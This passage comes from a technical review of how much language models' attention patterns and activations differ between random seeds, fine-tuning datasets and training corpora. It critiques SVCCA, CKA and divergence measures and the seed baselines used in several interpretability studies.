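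The Diabetes dataset was partly an exception. The model reads a hospital discharge summary and predicts whether the patient has diabetes. For patients who did, changing the attention usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these summaries reveal the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that nobody could tell whether a divergence was large without knowing how much ordinary models diverge, so they trained the same network with eight seeds. On SST, a set of short sentences from film reviews, attention changed surprisingly little. On the Diabetes summaries of patients without the disease, the runs already distributed attention fairly arbitrarily, which made the large divergences from Jain and Wallace's search less remarkable. These summaries contain no telltale words on which attention could concentrate. Length may also contribute, since Diabetes summaries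 average 1,858 tokens and SST sentences average 19.

Ordinary training on SST repeatedly produced similar attention patterns, although the task did not require them and many others would have worked. When Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones, the model's F1 score, a measure of classification performance, fell only from 0.831 to 0.822. They also trained models to copy the original model's predictions while attending differently. One of these reached an average divergence of 0.51 from the original's attention on SST, with an F1 score of 0.823. A model trained only to copy the predictions diverged by 0.08.

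Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, compared ten runs each of recurrent and convolutional networks and found less reassuring results. On average, 40–60% of the most important words differed between runs, and attention on the Diabetes data was again especially unstable. They also found that averaging the weights over the course of training reduced the standard deviation of the models' accuracy by 72% on average.

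These results are now mainly of historical interest. The networks had one attention distribution per text, so comparing two models did not require matching their heads, whereas a transformer has many heads whose outputs feed into later layers.

### Attention heads in 1,210 transformer runs

Bali and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments on transformers, training 26 designs of GPT-style language model. Twenty-four combine 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without feed-forward blocks, and with one of two training algorithms. They did 50 training runs of each of these, on two billion tokens of web text. The other two are 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small, with five runs each on nine billion tokens from a different web corpus.

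One run served as the anchor. It and the other runs processed the same 100 prompts, written by ChatGPT, and its heads were matched to theirs by cosine similarity within each layer. A head's stability is its average similarity to its matches in all the other runs. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. In most designs with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was around the middle, and the gap between the most and least stable layers widened with model depth.

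Taking the best match raises these scores. Suppose the similarities between unrelated heads are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 8 candidates would then score 0.64 on average, and the best of 16 would score 0.68. With these invented figures, a stability of 0.70 would be only slightly better than chance. The same effect may explain why the gap between layers was a little smaller in models with 16 heads than in comparable models with 8.

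Matching is also easier when a layer's heads resemble one another. Bali and colleagues found that heads were most alike within the early and late layers, where stability was also highest, and most distinct in the middle layers, where it was lowest. A first-layer head may score near 1.0 partly because several heads in the other run would have matched it about equally well. One could check this by comparing a head's best match in another run with its best match among the other heads of its own run. The head has a specific counterpart only if the match in the other run scores clearly higher.

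We also cannot convert these scores into Jensen-Shannon divergences. If two heads both give 0.9 of their attention to the first token and the remaining 0.1 to different tokens, their cosine similarity is 0.99, while their divergence is 0.069, a tenth of the maximum. Cosine similarity over a whole table also gives more weight to positions where attention is concentrated. A row with all its attention on one token counts fifty times as much as a row spread evenly over fifty tokens. To get a seed baseline for attention divergence, we therefore have to measure the divergence directly.

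Different runs can still have heads that perform the same function. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) searched Pythia, a family of openly released language models, for heads that attend to the previous token. Across nine seeds at each of four sizes, these heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, but their position in the network varied considerably more than their timing. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, most heads matched one at a similar depth, but those in the middle layers often matched heads in neighbouring layers. Matching only within a layer may therefore miss some counterparts.

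Some of the heads that vary between training runs still affect the model's predictions. Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The correlation between a head's stability and its importance was small and noisy, but it tended to become more negative in later layers. Unstable heads in those layers mattered more than unstable heads near the input.

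### Prompt length and weight decay

Stability fell most in the middle layers when prompts went from 5 words to 50. Bali and colleagues made the shorter prompts by truncating the longer ones, so under a causal mask, the attention at the first five words is the same in both versions. The fall must therefore come from the later positions, where the runs agree less. A seed baseline measured on short prompts would be too low for comparing data conditions on long ones.

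The training algorithm also affects stability. Half of the designs used Adam, a standard algorithm, and the other half used AdamW, a version with weight decay. AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without feed-forward blocks. The gains were small in the 2- and 4-layer models with these blocks. The models' ability to predict text hardly changed, so two groups of models with the same performance can have different seed baselines.

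Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads. The correlation between query weight size and head stability was negative in all 18 designs with four or more layers, though it ranged from −0.96 to −0.03. Two-layer designs add little evidence because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1. The researchers suggest that limiting weight growth makes runs more alike.

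Attention sinks could also explain part of the gain. Weight decay made sinks more common in Gu and colleagues' experiments, and two heads that both put most of their attention on the first token have a high cosine similarity however they distribute the rest. Recomputing stability without the first token would show how much of the gain remains. Whatever the explanation, news and fiction models should use the same optimizer and weight decay, because different settings could produce a difference that looks like an effect of the data.

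### Is the residual stream steadier than attention?

Bali and colleagues also compared the residual streams of different runs and found them consistently more stable than the attention heads that feed into them. This would help explain how runs with different attention patterns can give similar outputs. But they scored the residual stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, and neither score has a chance baseline. CKA can also stay high when two runs differ in many directions that each have little variance. The result shows that the runs share their dominant structure, but not that activations vary less than attention on a common scale.

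Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, came to the opposite conclusion about BERT, that attention is far more consistent between runs than activations are. They compared the 25 runs that Sellam and colleagues released. After aligning the runs, they measured distances between activations of about 0.02 in the first six layers, rising to over 0.06 in the last ones. The distances between attention weights were between 0.0002 and 0.0004.

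These numbers aren't comparable either, because attention weights are small. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over half of a 128-token text, and another spreads it evenly over the other half. At every token, one weight is 1/64 and the other is zero, so the mean squared difference is about 0.00024. This is within the range that Ren and colleagues report, even though the two heads never attend to the same token and their Jensen-Shannon divergence is the maximum, 0.693. The two studies therefore don't establish whether attention or activations vary more with the seed. Answering this would require both measures on the same runs, each with its own chance baseline.

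The studies' evidence on depth is more useful, because each study compares layers within its own models. The BERT runs differed more in deeper layers, and so did three runs of an image transformer in *TextTeacher* (2026). Attention in Bali and colleagues' models was least stable in the middle layers. An average over all layers would hide such patterns, so a study needs a seed baseline for each layer.

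### Do runs differ by more than a linear map?

SVCCA treats two layers as equivalent if an invertible linear map connects them. If the activations of runs with different seeds differed only by such a map, the SVCCA distance between the runs would be close to zero.

Some evidence suggests that much of the difference is of this kind. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine runs of a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions, and examines the rotation R between pairs of runs. The squared distance between R and the identity I, which leaves every coordinate in place, is

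‖R − I‖² = 512 + 512 − 2 × (sum of R's diagonal entries).

A random rotation in this many dimensions has a diagonal sum close to zero, so the distance is about √1024 = 32. The measured average was 31.99. Reordering the neurons as favorably as possible reduced the distance only to 29.6, about as expected for a random rotation. Comparing these runs neuron by neuron would therefore be pointless. But the best-fitting rotation between two unrelated layers would also look random, so these figures don't measure how well the runs agree after rotation.

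Ren and colleagues argue that a linear map isn't enough. They averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens and trained a small invertible network to turn one BERT run's sentence vectors into another's. Each step of this network leaves some dimensions unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the rest. One can undo the step by recomputing the scale and shift from the unchanged dimensions. The whole network can be strongly nonlinear, but it never maps two different vectors to the same one.

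They then tested whether the maps preserve what a model needs. They fine-tuned the BERT runs on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, classifying film reviews and detecting paraphrases. In each pair of models, they replaced the second model's last layer of activations with the mapped activations of the first and kept the second model's classifier. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent, along with the distance that remained between sentence vectors on held-out text from the first task:

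| Map | Remaining distance | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation | 0.153 | 30 | 45 | 52 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.053 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Linear regression | 0.102 | 37 | 54 | 46 |
| Invertible network | 0.046 | 76 | 74 | 86 |
| Unrestricted network | 0.037 | 30 | 64 | 54 |
| Random labels | – | 34 | 50 | 53 |

SVCCA left a distance of 0.118, but the accuracy test did not include SVCCA. Only the invertible network did well on all three tasks. The unrestricted network left the smallest distance, but its accuracy on sentence pairs was no better than guessing, so a small distance did not guarantee that the second model could use the result.

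The linear results are suspiciously poor. On the sentences used for fitting, no linear map should leave a smaller squared distance than least-squares regression. But on the first task, regression left 0.100 on these sentences and projection-weighted CCA left 0.055. Projection weighting also keeps the same directions and changes only how the correlations are averaged, so it should give the same map as ordinary CCA. The methods were apparently not fitted or scored in the same way.

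A linear map should also work if both classifiers are linear. If the first model's class scores are XC and the second classifier multiplies its input by a matrix D with independent columns, then some matrix P satisfies PD = I. The linear map CP gives (XCP)D = XC, so the second classifier reproduces the first model's scores exactly, apart from constants that one can add. Near-random accuracy would therefore mean that the fitting procedure failed to find this map even though it exists.

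More recent results are similar. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, fitted linear maps with an added constant between the final activations of independently trained language models. The mapped activations largely preserved performance on classification tasks. Generating text from them with the other model's output layer worked for only some pairs of models, so these maps don't always preserve everything needed to generate text.

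Runs may well differ nonlinearly, but Ren and colleagues' comparison is weak evidence of how much. Allowing more flexible maps could also hide the effect of the data. Any two layers that give each input its own activation vector are related by some one-to-one map, even if the models learned from entirely different data, so a measure that treated layers related by any such map as equivalent would find no difference between them.

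### The baseline changes during training

Runs don't simply grow more alike as they improve. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at points throughout their 143,000 training steps. They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the runs' predictions of the next token and found four phases:

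| Training steps | Predictions of different runs | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly change | Little, and all tokens are still about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Quickly become more alike | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Quickly become less alike | To use context |
| After 2,000 | Slowly become more alike again | To make better use of earlier text |

The runs converged in the second phase because token frequencies are the same for every run, so models that predict only from frequency must make similar predictions. In the third phase, they began to use context in different ways and diverged, even as each run's predictions continued to improve. Larger models converged faster in the last phase, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

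This study concerns outputs, and SVCCA and attention divergence may not change in the same way over training. But it gives reason to doubt that a baseline from one stage of training applies to another. If a fiction corpus is smaller than a news corpus and the fiction models train for fewer steps, the two groups may be in different phases.

The variation between runs also depends on the token. The runs ended with similar predictions for frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of". Their predictions varied more for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and for rare tokens they differed more after training than before. News and fiction probably differ most in these content words and rare words, so the seed baseline is likely to be highest on the words where one would look for an effect of the data. A baseline computed mostly on common words would be too low.

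Models with similar accuracy can also disagree on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs in PolyPythias with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two runs agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On multiple-choice tests, kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000. They suspect the early peak occurred because all the runs first chose the same wrong answers.

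Van der Wal and colleagues describe the runs' internal representations as stable across seeds, but their evidence is indirect. They trained simple classifiers to read properties such as parts of speech from the activations, and got similar results for every seed. They also measured how these classifiers changed between checkpoints of the same run. Two runs can encode parts of speech equally well and still have a large SVCCA distance, so neither result establishes what SVCCA distance to expect between runs that differ only in seed.

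### Outlier runs

Training loss spiked in two of the ten PolyPythias runs with 410 million parameters, those with seeds 3 and 4, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. Van der Wal and colleagues also tracked statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and variance, and found that these differed from the other runs long before accuracy fell.

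Even a few outlier runs can distort a seed baseline, because each run appears in many pairs. If two of ten runs are outliers, 17 of the 45 pairs include at least one of them. If ordinary pairs have a distance of 0.15 and pairs with an outlier have a distance of 0.40, the outliers raise the average from 0.15 to 0.24, which could hide a real effect of the data, while the median stays at 0.15. If a study had only one fiction model and it happened to be an outlier, the failed run would look like an effect of fiction.

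Published studies treat these runs differently. Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so four of their ten pairs at 410 million parameters include an outlier. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, excluded seeds 3 and 4 because of the loss spikes. The outputs of the remaining seven runs differed by about 0.1 bits per byte of text, whereas models of different sizes differed by 0.15 to 1.7. In these models, changing the seed altered the output about as much as a thousand steps early in training.

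Researchers can reasonably exclude failed runs if they set the rule in advance and base it on something like training loss rather than the distance they are studying. Removing runs because they look different from the others would make the baseline too low.

### Why these runs can't show an effect of data

All of these experiments hold the training data fixed, so they provide only a baseline for how much models differ across seeds. Suppose two models with Bali and colleagues' 8-layer design were trained, one on news and the other on fiction. If their head similarity in the fifth layer were 0.70, different seeds alone could explain the difference between them. A similarity of 0.60 would be more interesting, but it would still be weak evidence of an effect from the data unless the comparison used the same prompts, matching rule and training settings, and we knew how much individual pairs of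 runs vary around the average.

Borrowing a baseline is risky even when all of these match, because the training data can change the baseline. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trains models on different numbers of tasks, with three seeds each. The CKA between runs trained on the same tasks rose with the number of tasks, and with two tasks it was at least 0.89 for every combination. Changing the training signal can have a similar effect. In *TextTeacher*, adding language guidance when training image models made the deeper layers of different runs more alike.

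News and fiction might therefore have different seed baselines. Suppose that pairs of news models have an average distance of 0.10, pairs of fiction models 0.20, and mixed pairs 0.15. The mixed distance is midway between the two baselines, about where it would be if both groups varied around the same average representation. In this example, fiction makes the runs more variable without moving their average, but only repeated runs on fiction could reveal that. Someone with repeated runs on news alone would see that 0.15 exceeds 0.10 and might mistakenly conclude that fiction leads models to different representations.

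## Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint on different data

Developers often fine-tune an existing checkpoint instead of training a new model, so many models with different training data share a starting point. Hao and colleagues used SVCCA and the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare such models. They found that fine-tuning changes attention mainly in the last layers, and activations in the intermediate and last layers. But two runs on the same dataset also differ most in the last layers, and they didn't separate this variation from the effect of the data.

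### Four datasets and one starting point

The experiments use BERT-large, which has 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads and 1,024 neurons in its output. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned it on four datasets. MNLI and RTE ask whether one sentence follows from another, MRPC asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, and SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The training settings also differ. In this table, the numbers of steps follow from the usual sizes of the training sets:

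| Dataset | Training examples | Learning rate | Batch size | Passes through the data | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 0.00003 | 64 | 3 | 18,400 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 0.00003 | 64 | 4 | 4,200 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 0.00001 | 16 | 5 | 1,150 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 0.00001 | 32 | 5 | 390 |

Hao and colleagues made three comparisons at every layer:

- **Fine-tuned against original.** They compared each fine-tuned model with the original BERT.
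- **Seed against seed.** They fine-tuned two models on the same dataset with different seeds. Here the seed affects the order of the examples, the random switching-off of neurons during training, and the initial weights of the small classifier added on top. The rest of BERT starts out identical.
- **Dataset against dataset.** They compared models fine-tuned on MNLI and RTE, on MRPC and RTE, and on MRPC and SST-2. The probe set for each pair contained 200 examples from each of its two datasets.

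Because all the models start from the same weights, Hao and colleagues can compare attention heads that have the same number. Head 5 starts out identical in every model, and fine-tuning only adjusts it. Swapping two heads would require large, coordinated changes to their weights, which a few thousand small updates are very unlikely to produce. The low divergences in the early layers support this, since swapped heads would usually attend to different tokens. Separate pretraining runs number their heads arbitrarily, so their heads have to be matched before they can be compared.

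Starting from the same checkpoint also makes the models more alike overall. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) plots layer-5 representations from pretraining runs that differ only in seed. The plots became markedly different early in training and stayed that way. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compares image models fine-tuned on bird photographs. Two models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds had an average similarity of about 0.89, compared with about 0.80 for models pretrained by different methods. A baseline measured across fine-tuning seeds is therefore likely to understate how much models trained from scratch differ because of seed alone.

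### What changed at each layer

Hao and colleagues plot their results as curves and describe them in words:

| Comparison | Attention divergence | SVCCA distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and original | Small in low and intermediate layers, large in the last layers | Larger in higher layers |
| Two seeds, MNLI or SST-2 | Small in low and intermediate layers, larger in the last layers | Rises gradually, most clearly in the last layers |
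| Two seeds, MRPC | Larger from about layer 9 | Rises clearly from layer 13 |
| Two datasets | Small up to layer 7, then larger | Small up to layer 7, then larger |

The models fine-tuned on MNLI and RTE were the most similar pair, and those fine-tuned on MRPC and SST-2 were the least similar. Hao and colleagues conclude that models differ more in their intermediate and last layers when their training datasets are less alike.

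A distance that rises with depth doesn't show where fine-tuning changed the weights. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a change in layer 5 affects all 19 layers after it. If fine-tuning changed every layer by the same small amount, the effects could accumulate and make the last layer look the most changed. The same applies to attention, because a head's attention weights depend on its input as well as its query and key weights.

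Hao and colleagues therefore tested layers one at a time. They restored one layer of a fine-tuned model to its original weights and measured how far the final layer's output moved. Restoring any one of layers 0 to 10 had little effect, while restoring an intermediate or late layer had more. The distances are on a scale from about 0.02 to 0.10, whereas the axis for the comparison with the original BERT is labelled up to 0.4. This suggests that no single layer accounts for most of the change.

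### How much of the difference comes from the data?

The seed curves and the dataset curves have much the same shape, low in the early layers and higher in the late ones, so the shape alone is no evidence that the data has an effect. An effect would show in how far the dataset curves rise above the seed curves, but the paper doesn't subtract one from the other or give the values in a table.

The axis labels allow only a rough estimate. For attention divergence, they go up to 0.3 in the seed comparison and 0.5 in the dataset comparison. If the highest curve in each plot comes close to the top label, subtracting the seed distance leaves about 0.2 of the 0.5, or 40%. For SVCCA, the labels stop at 0.4 in both plots, so the two peaks could be nearly equal and little or nothing might remain. This compares only the highest points, which may belong to different layers and datasets, but it suggests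 that the evidence that data has an effect is stronger for attention than for activations.

Even with exact values, the subtraction would be unreliable. Each dataset has only one pair of seeds, so we can't tell how much the seed distance varies from pair to pair. The plots include no seed curve for RTE, although two of the three dataset pairs involve it. The probe sets also differ. A proper baseline for MRPC and SST-2 would compare two MRPC models, and separately two SST-2 models, on the same 400 examples used to compare MRPC with SST-2.

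MRPC causes another problem because its runs diverged earliest in the network. If they vary more than runs on the other datasets, both pairs that include an MRPC model will be further apart for that reason alone. The remaining pair, SST-2 and RTE, would then look the most similar even if the content of the data had no effect, and this is the pair Hao and colleagues found to be most similar. This can't explain why MRPC was further from SST-2 than from RTE, since both pairs include MRPC. But RTE training lasted only about 390 steps at a low learning rate, so the RTE model may have stayed closer to the original BERT.

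The training settings could also cause differences between the models. MNLI training took 47 times as many steps as RTE training, at three times the learning rate, yet the MNLI and RTE models were the most similar pair. The MRPC and RTE models, which had the same learning rate and number of passes, differed more. This is some evidence that the settings don't explain all of the differences.

Hæstrup and Kristensen-McLachlan, in *From Performance to Process*, show that training settings can still matter. They fine-tuned four models of the BERT family on MNLI, MRPC and SST-2, and tracked how the predictions changed during training. With the same settings for every dataset, the curves from different experiments rose and fell together. With settings tuned separately for each model and dataset, the curves were much noisier and no longer aligned. They studied only outputs and judged the curves by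 eye, so we can't tell from their work how much of the distances Hao and colleagues measured came from the settings.

Using the same number of steps for every dataset still leaves the number of passes through the data unequal. Hæstrup and Kristensen-McLachlan used a common setting of 5,000 steps with 64 examples each, which is about 87 passes through MRPC but less than one through MNLI. Equalizing both steps and passes requires cutting the datasets to the same size.

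Input format is harder to equalize. SST-2 examples are single sentences, while the other three datasets contain pairs. In the MRPC and SST-2 comparison, each model therefore processes 200 examples in a format absent from its fine-tuning data. The models may differ on these examples because of the format rather than the subject matter or style.

### Four hundred rows or many thousands?

The reliability of the SVCCA results also depends on whether each row of the activation matrix is a token or a whole example, which the paper doesn't specify. If each row is a token, 400 examples of 40 tokens each would give 16,000 rows, which is plenty for 1,024 neurons. But longer inputs would contribute more rows, so MRPC's sentence pairs would outweigh SST-2's single sentences.

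If each example gave only one row, there would be at most 399 directions after centring. The paper's formula divides the sum of the correlations by the layer's width, so the score could not exceed 399/1,024, or 0.39. Even two identical models would have a distance of at least 0.61, which is beyond the range of the plots. So either the rows are tokens, or the code divides by the number of directions kept. The second seems likely even if the rows are tokens, because under the printed formula a distance of 0.02, the low end of the scale in the restoration test, would require truncation to keep at least 1,004 of the 1,024 directions.

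If SVCCA used one row per example and averaged the correlations over all the directions kept, the distances would be too low, because so few rows force many of the correlations to equal 1. For example, if it kept 300 directions in each model, the distance could not exceed 0.33, no matter what the models had learned.

This problem probably affects a later study, *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (Du and Nguyen, 2023), which includes the repeated runs missing from Hao and colleagues' work. Du and Nguyen fine-tuned BERT-large with 20 seeds on each of three small datasets, including RTE and MRPC, which gives 190 pairs of runs per dataset. They compared the runs with SVCCA, CKA and Procrustes distance. The three measures rose and fell together across layers, with correlations above 0.77.

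SVCCA failed another test, which used runs at a higher learning rate. About half of these runs did not learn the task. Failed runs typically have very small gradients, so their weights stay closer to the shared starting point and the runs should be more alike. CKA and Procrustes distance showed this greater similarity, but SVCCA could not distinguish failed from successful runs in the lower layers. Du and Nguyen suggest that SVCCA is insensitive to small differences there, and they left it out of their later analyses.

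If so, SVCCA would be poor evidence for Hao and colleagues' claim that low layers hardly change. But Du and Nguyen's matrices have one row per example, and their RTE test set is half of a 277-example validation set. That gives about 139 rows, which is very few for 1,024 neurons. If SVCCA kept 100 directions in each run, at least 62 of the 100 correlations would have to equal 1. The failure may therefore be due to the small probe set, and repeating the test with one row per token would show whether it is.

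Du and Nguyen also found that runs on the larger SST-2 dataset were more stable. This agrees with Hao and colleagues' seed comparison, where MRPC runs diverged at earlier layers than runs on SST-2 or MNLI. The difference between seeds on a large fine-tuning set would therefore be too low a baseline for a small one.

### Do the last layers always change most?

Other studies of BERT mostly agree that they do. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) measured how much fine-tuning changed a 12-layer BERT. They computed the similarity between every pair of 5,000 tokens in each model, then correlated the two sets of similarities. They repeated the pretraining three times and averaged the results. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the second-to-last layer still had a correlation of 0.84 with the original. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, a set of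 questions about Wikipedia passages, the model changed little up to layer 7, then diverged quickly from the original in the later layers.

Merchant and colleagues then froze the lower layers during fine-tuning. MNLI accuracy dropped little unless they also froze the last two layers. This is better evidence than a rising distance curve, because the accuracy can't have depended on changes to frozen layers. But the depth of the change depended on the task. Fine-tuning for dependency parsing, which identifies the grammatical relations between words, changed the model from layers 4 and 5 upwards.

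The changes in the upper layers are also limited. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) reports that even the higher layers kept a correlation above 0.5 with their original state after fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) uses plain cosine similarity. This is reasonable for models that start from the same checkpoint, because each neuron keeps its index during fine-tuning. For BERT-base on three datasets, the similarity was close to 1 in the first layers and dropped most clearly after layer 10.

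The pattern extends to much larger models. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared released base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The average activation vector also shifted sharply in the last five layers. Neither SVCCA nor CKA can detect this shift, because both subtract each neuron's mean before comparing.

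Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models themselves and measured how much the attention weights of each layer changed. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the change was about 0.05 in early layers and over 0.10 in the last. Changes accumulating from earlier layers can't explain this difference, because they measured the weights directly. They report that the differences between base and fine-tuned models persisted across random seeds, but that comparison used one released checkpoint of each kind, so the seeds can hardly represent new training runs.

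The evidence is less consistent for attention. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on six datasets covering sentiment, question answering and translation. Measured by CKA, the activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers for every model and task. The layers whose attention patterns changed most varied with the model and the task. Hao and colleagues' finding about late attention may therefore be specific to BERT or to classification.

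Li and colleagues measured attention change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit. It averaged about 7 to 10 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, but between 0 and 1 for a seven-billion-parameter one. With natural logarithms, an average of 7 corresponds to attention weights that differ by a factor of about 1,100. The Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed 0.693, so the gap between the two models would look much smaller.

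The choice of probe set can also determine whether the late layers appear to change. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares Google's Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. On web text, the two had similar activations at corresponding layers, but on prompts that tested instruction-following, their activations in the later layers were much less similar. Merchant and colleagues found the same with BERT. Fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD changed its representations of examples from that dataset much more than its representations of Wikipedia sentences. Someone who fine-tuned a model on fiction and tested it only on news could easily miss most of the change.

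The form of a model's output also affects how similar its activations are to another model's. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) studies models that control robots from camera images. At layer 31, the average activations of a model that produces actions as tokens and one that produces them as continuous numbers had a cosine similarity between 0.917 and 0.938. Four models with continuous outputs, fine-tuned on different sets of tasks, had similarities between 0.973 and 0.992 at the same layer, so the type of output made more difference than the choice of fine-tuning data. This is a minor problem for Hao and colleagues, whose models were all classifiers, but it would matter when comparing a classifier with a model that writes text.

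### Large changes in unimportant layers

Li and colleagues found that the connections most important for the task were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones where attention had changed most. They estimated each connection's importance from how the output would change if the connection carried the signal from a corrupted input. As a check, they replaced the signals on the 400 highest-ranked connections, which reduced performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random connections.

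*Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) found something similar in two models related to BERT. Across twelve tasks, the later layers of a fine-tuned model closely resembled one another, and removing the top few did not hurt performance. These layers may change a lot during fine-tuning and still contribute little to performance.

Zhao and colleagues tried to locate the useful changes by swapping blocks of layers between base and fine-tuned models. On a broad knowledge test, swapping the first or last fifth of the layers reduced accuracy by 0.001 or 0.002, while swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. These differences are too small to rank the layers without repeated runs. Their training experiment gives clearer results. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of a set of school mathematics problems when they fine-tuned only a block of upper-middle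 layers, compared with 28% when they tuned all layers.

Which layers matter may depend more on the starting checkpoint than on the fine-tuning data. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) ranks a model's layers using its loss after fine-tuning. Rankings from different fine-tuning datasets had average correlations between 0.61 and 0.87. In one Llama model, the representations changed most from layer to layer between layers 8 and 14, well before the end of the network. (This compares neighbouring layers of one model, so it doesn't contradict the finding that fine-tuning changes the last layers most.)

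### A controlled change of data with repeated runs

In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of the data. They fine-tuned one Llama checkpoint on seven mixtures of harmless and harmful examples, with three seeds for each mixture. The data source also stayed the same, so the 21 runs differed mainly in the share of harmful examples.

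Their measure represents each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed reference sentences. It measures whether sentences about social groups are closer to negative statements, such as "This person is unreliable", than they were in the original model. On this measure, models trained on harmless data remained well apart from those trained on harmful data when the seed changed. Most of the shift occurred as the share of harmful data rose from 0% to 10%, and scores on a separate test of stereotypes changed over the same range.

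This is good evidence that changing the fine-tuning data can have a larger effect than changing the seed. But the researchers chose data likely to change the models in a particular way, and used a measure designed to detect that change. General distances were less sensitive. Jeliński and colleagues tested how well each measure identified cases where bias had increased, using a related set of models made by averaging the weights of a harmless and a harmful model in different proportions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their measure scored 0.96 and 0.95 on two benchmarks, while CKA scored 0.86 and 0.75. They did not try SVCCA because they had only 50 sentences per group for a layer of 4,096 neurons.

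## Models trained from scratch on different data

When two models train from scratch on different data, the data can shape every layer, including the early layers that fine-tuning hardly changes. In the main SVCCA study of such models, a language model trained on five kinds of text and another trained on only one kind had similar first layers and very different last layers. Better-controlled experiments found the same pattern in image networks trained on different datasets. But as with fine-tuned models, this pattern alone is weak evidence that the data caused the differences.

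### Five kinds of review against one

In *Understanding Domain Learning in Language Models Through Subpopulation Analysis*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) trained BERT-base models to fill in missing words in Amazon reviews. They trained a mixed model on 50,000 reviews, with 10,000 each for books, clothing, electronics, home goods and films. They also trained five specialist models, each on the mixed model's 10,000 reviews for one category. All the models started from the same initial weights.

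The researchers then ran the mixed model and each specialist on 2,500 held-out reviews of the specialist's kind. They calculated SVCCA scores for all words, using the 99% variance rule, and for two smaller sets. Domain-specific words, such as "autobiographical" for books, appear in at least 20 reviews of one kind and at most 10 of all the others. General words, such as "friend", appear in at least 20 reviews of every kind. These are the SVCCA scores for the full-size models:

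| Specialist | Embedding layer, all words | Last layer, all words | Last layer, general words | Last layer, domain-specific words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Clothing | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Electronics | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Home | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Films | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.76 |

The embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector before any attention, was much more similar across models than the last layer. A smaller experiment with how-to guides gave similar results. For guides about health, the scores were 0.85 in the embedding layer and 0.34 in the last layer. Domain-specific words scored 0.55 in the last layer.

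Zhao, Ziser and Cohen take a high score as a sign that the mixed model stores information specific to that kind of review, because the specialist was trained only on those reviews. They conclude that the mixed model keeps more of this information in its lower layers, and that a large enough mixed model represents domain-specific words much as each specialist does. But a model trained only on book reviews also learns ordinary English, so a high score could come from what all the reviews have in common. The experiment also has no second run on the same data, so it can't rule out several other explanations.

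### Ten untrained models as a control

The researchers considered one of these explanations themselves. SVCCA detects only linear relationships, and each layer of a network adds nonlinear steps, so scores might fall with depth even if training had no effect. To check, they created ten models with random weights and compared all 45 pairs. The first layer scored 0.139 higher than the last on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.001. After training, the gap between the mixed model and the Books specialist was 0.428. (The scores in the table differ by 0.47, so the two figures may come from different points in training.)

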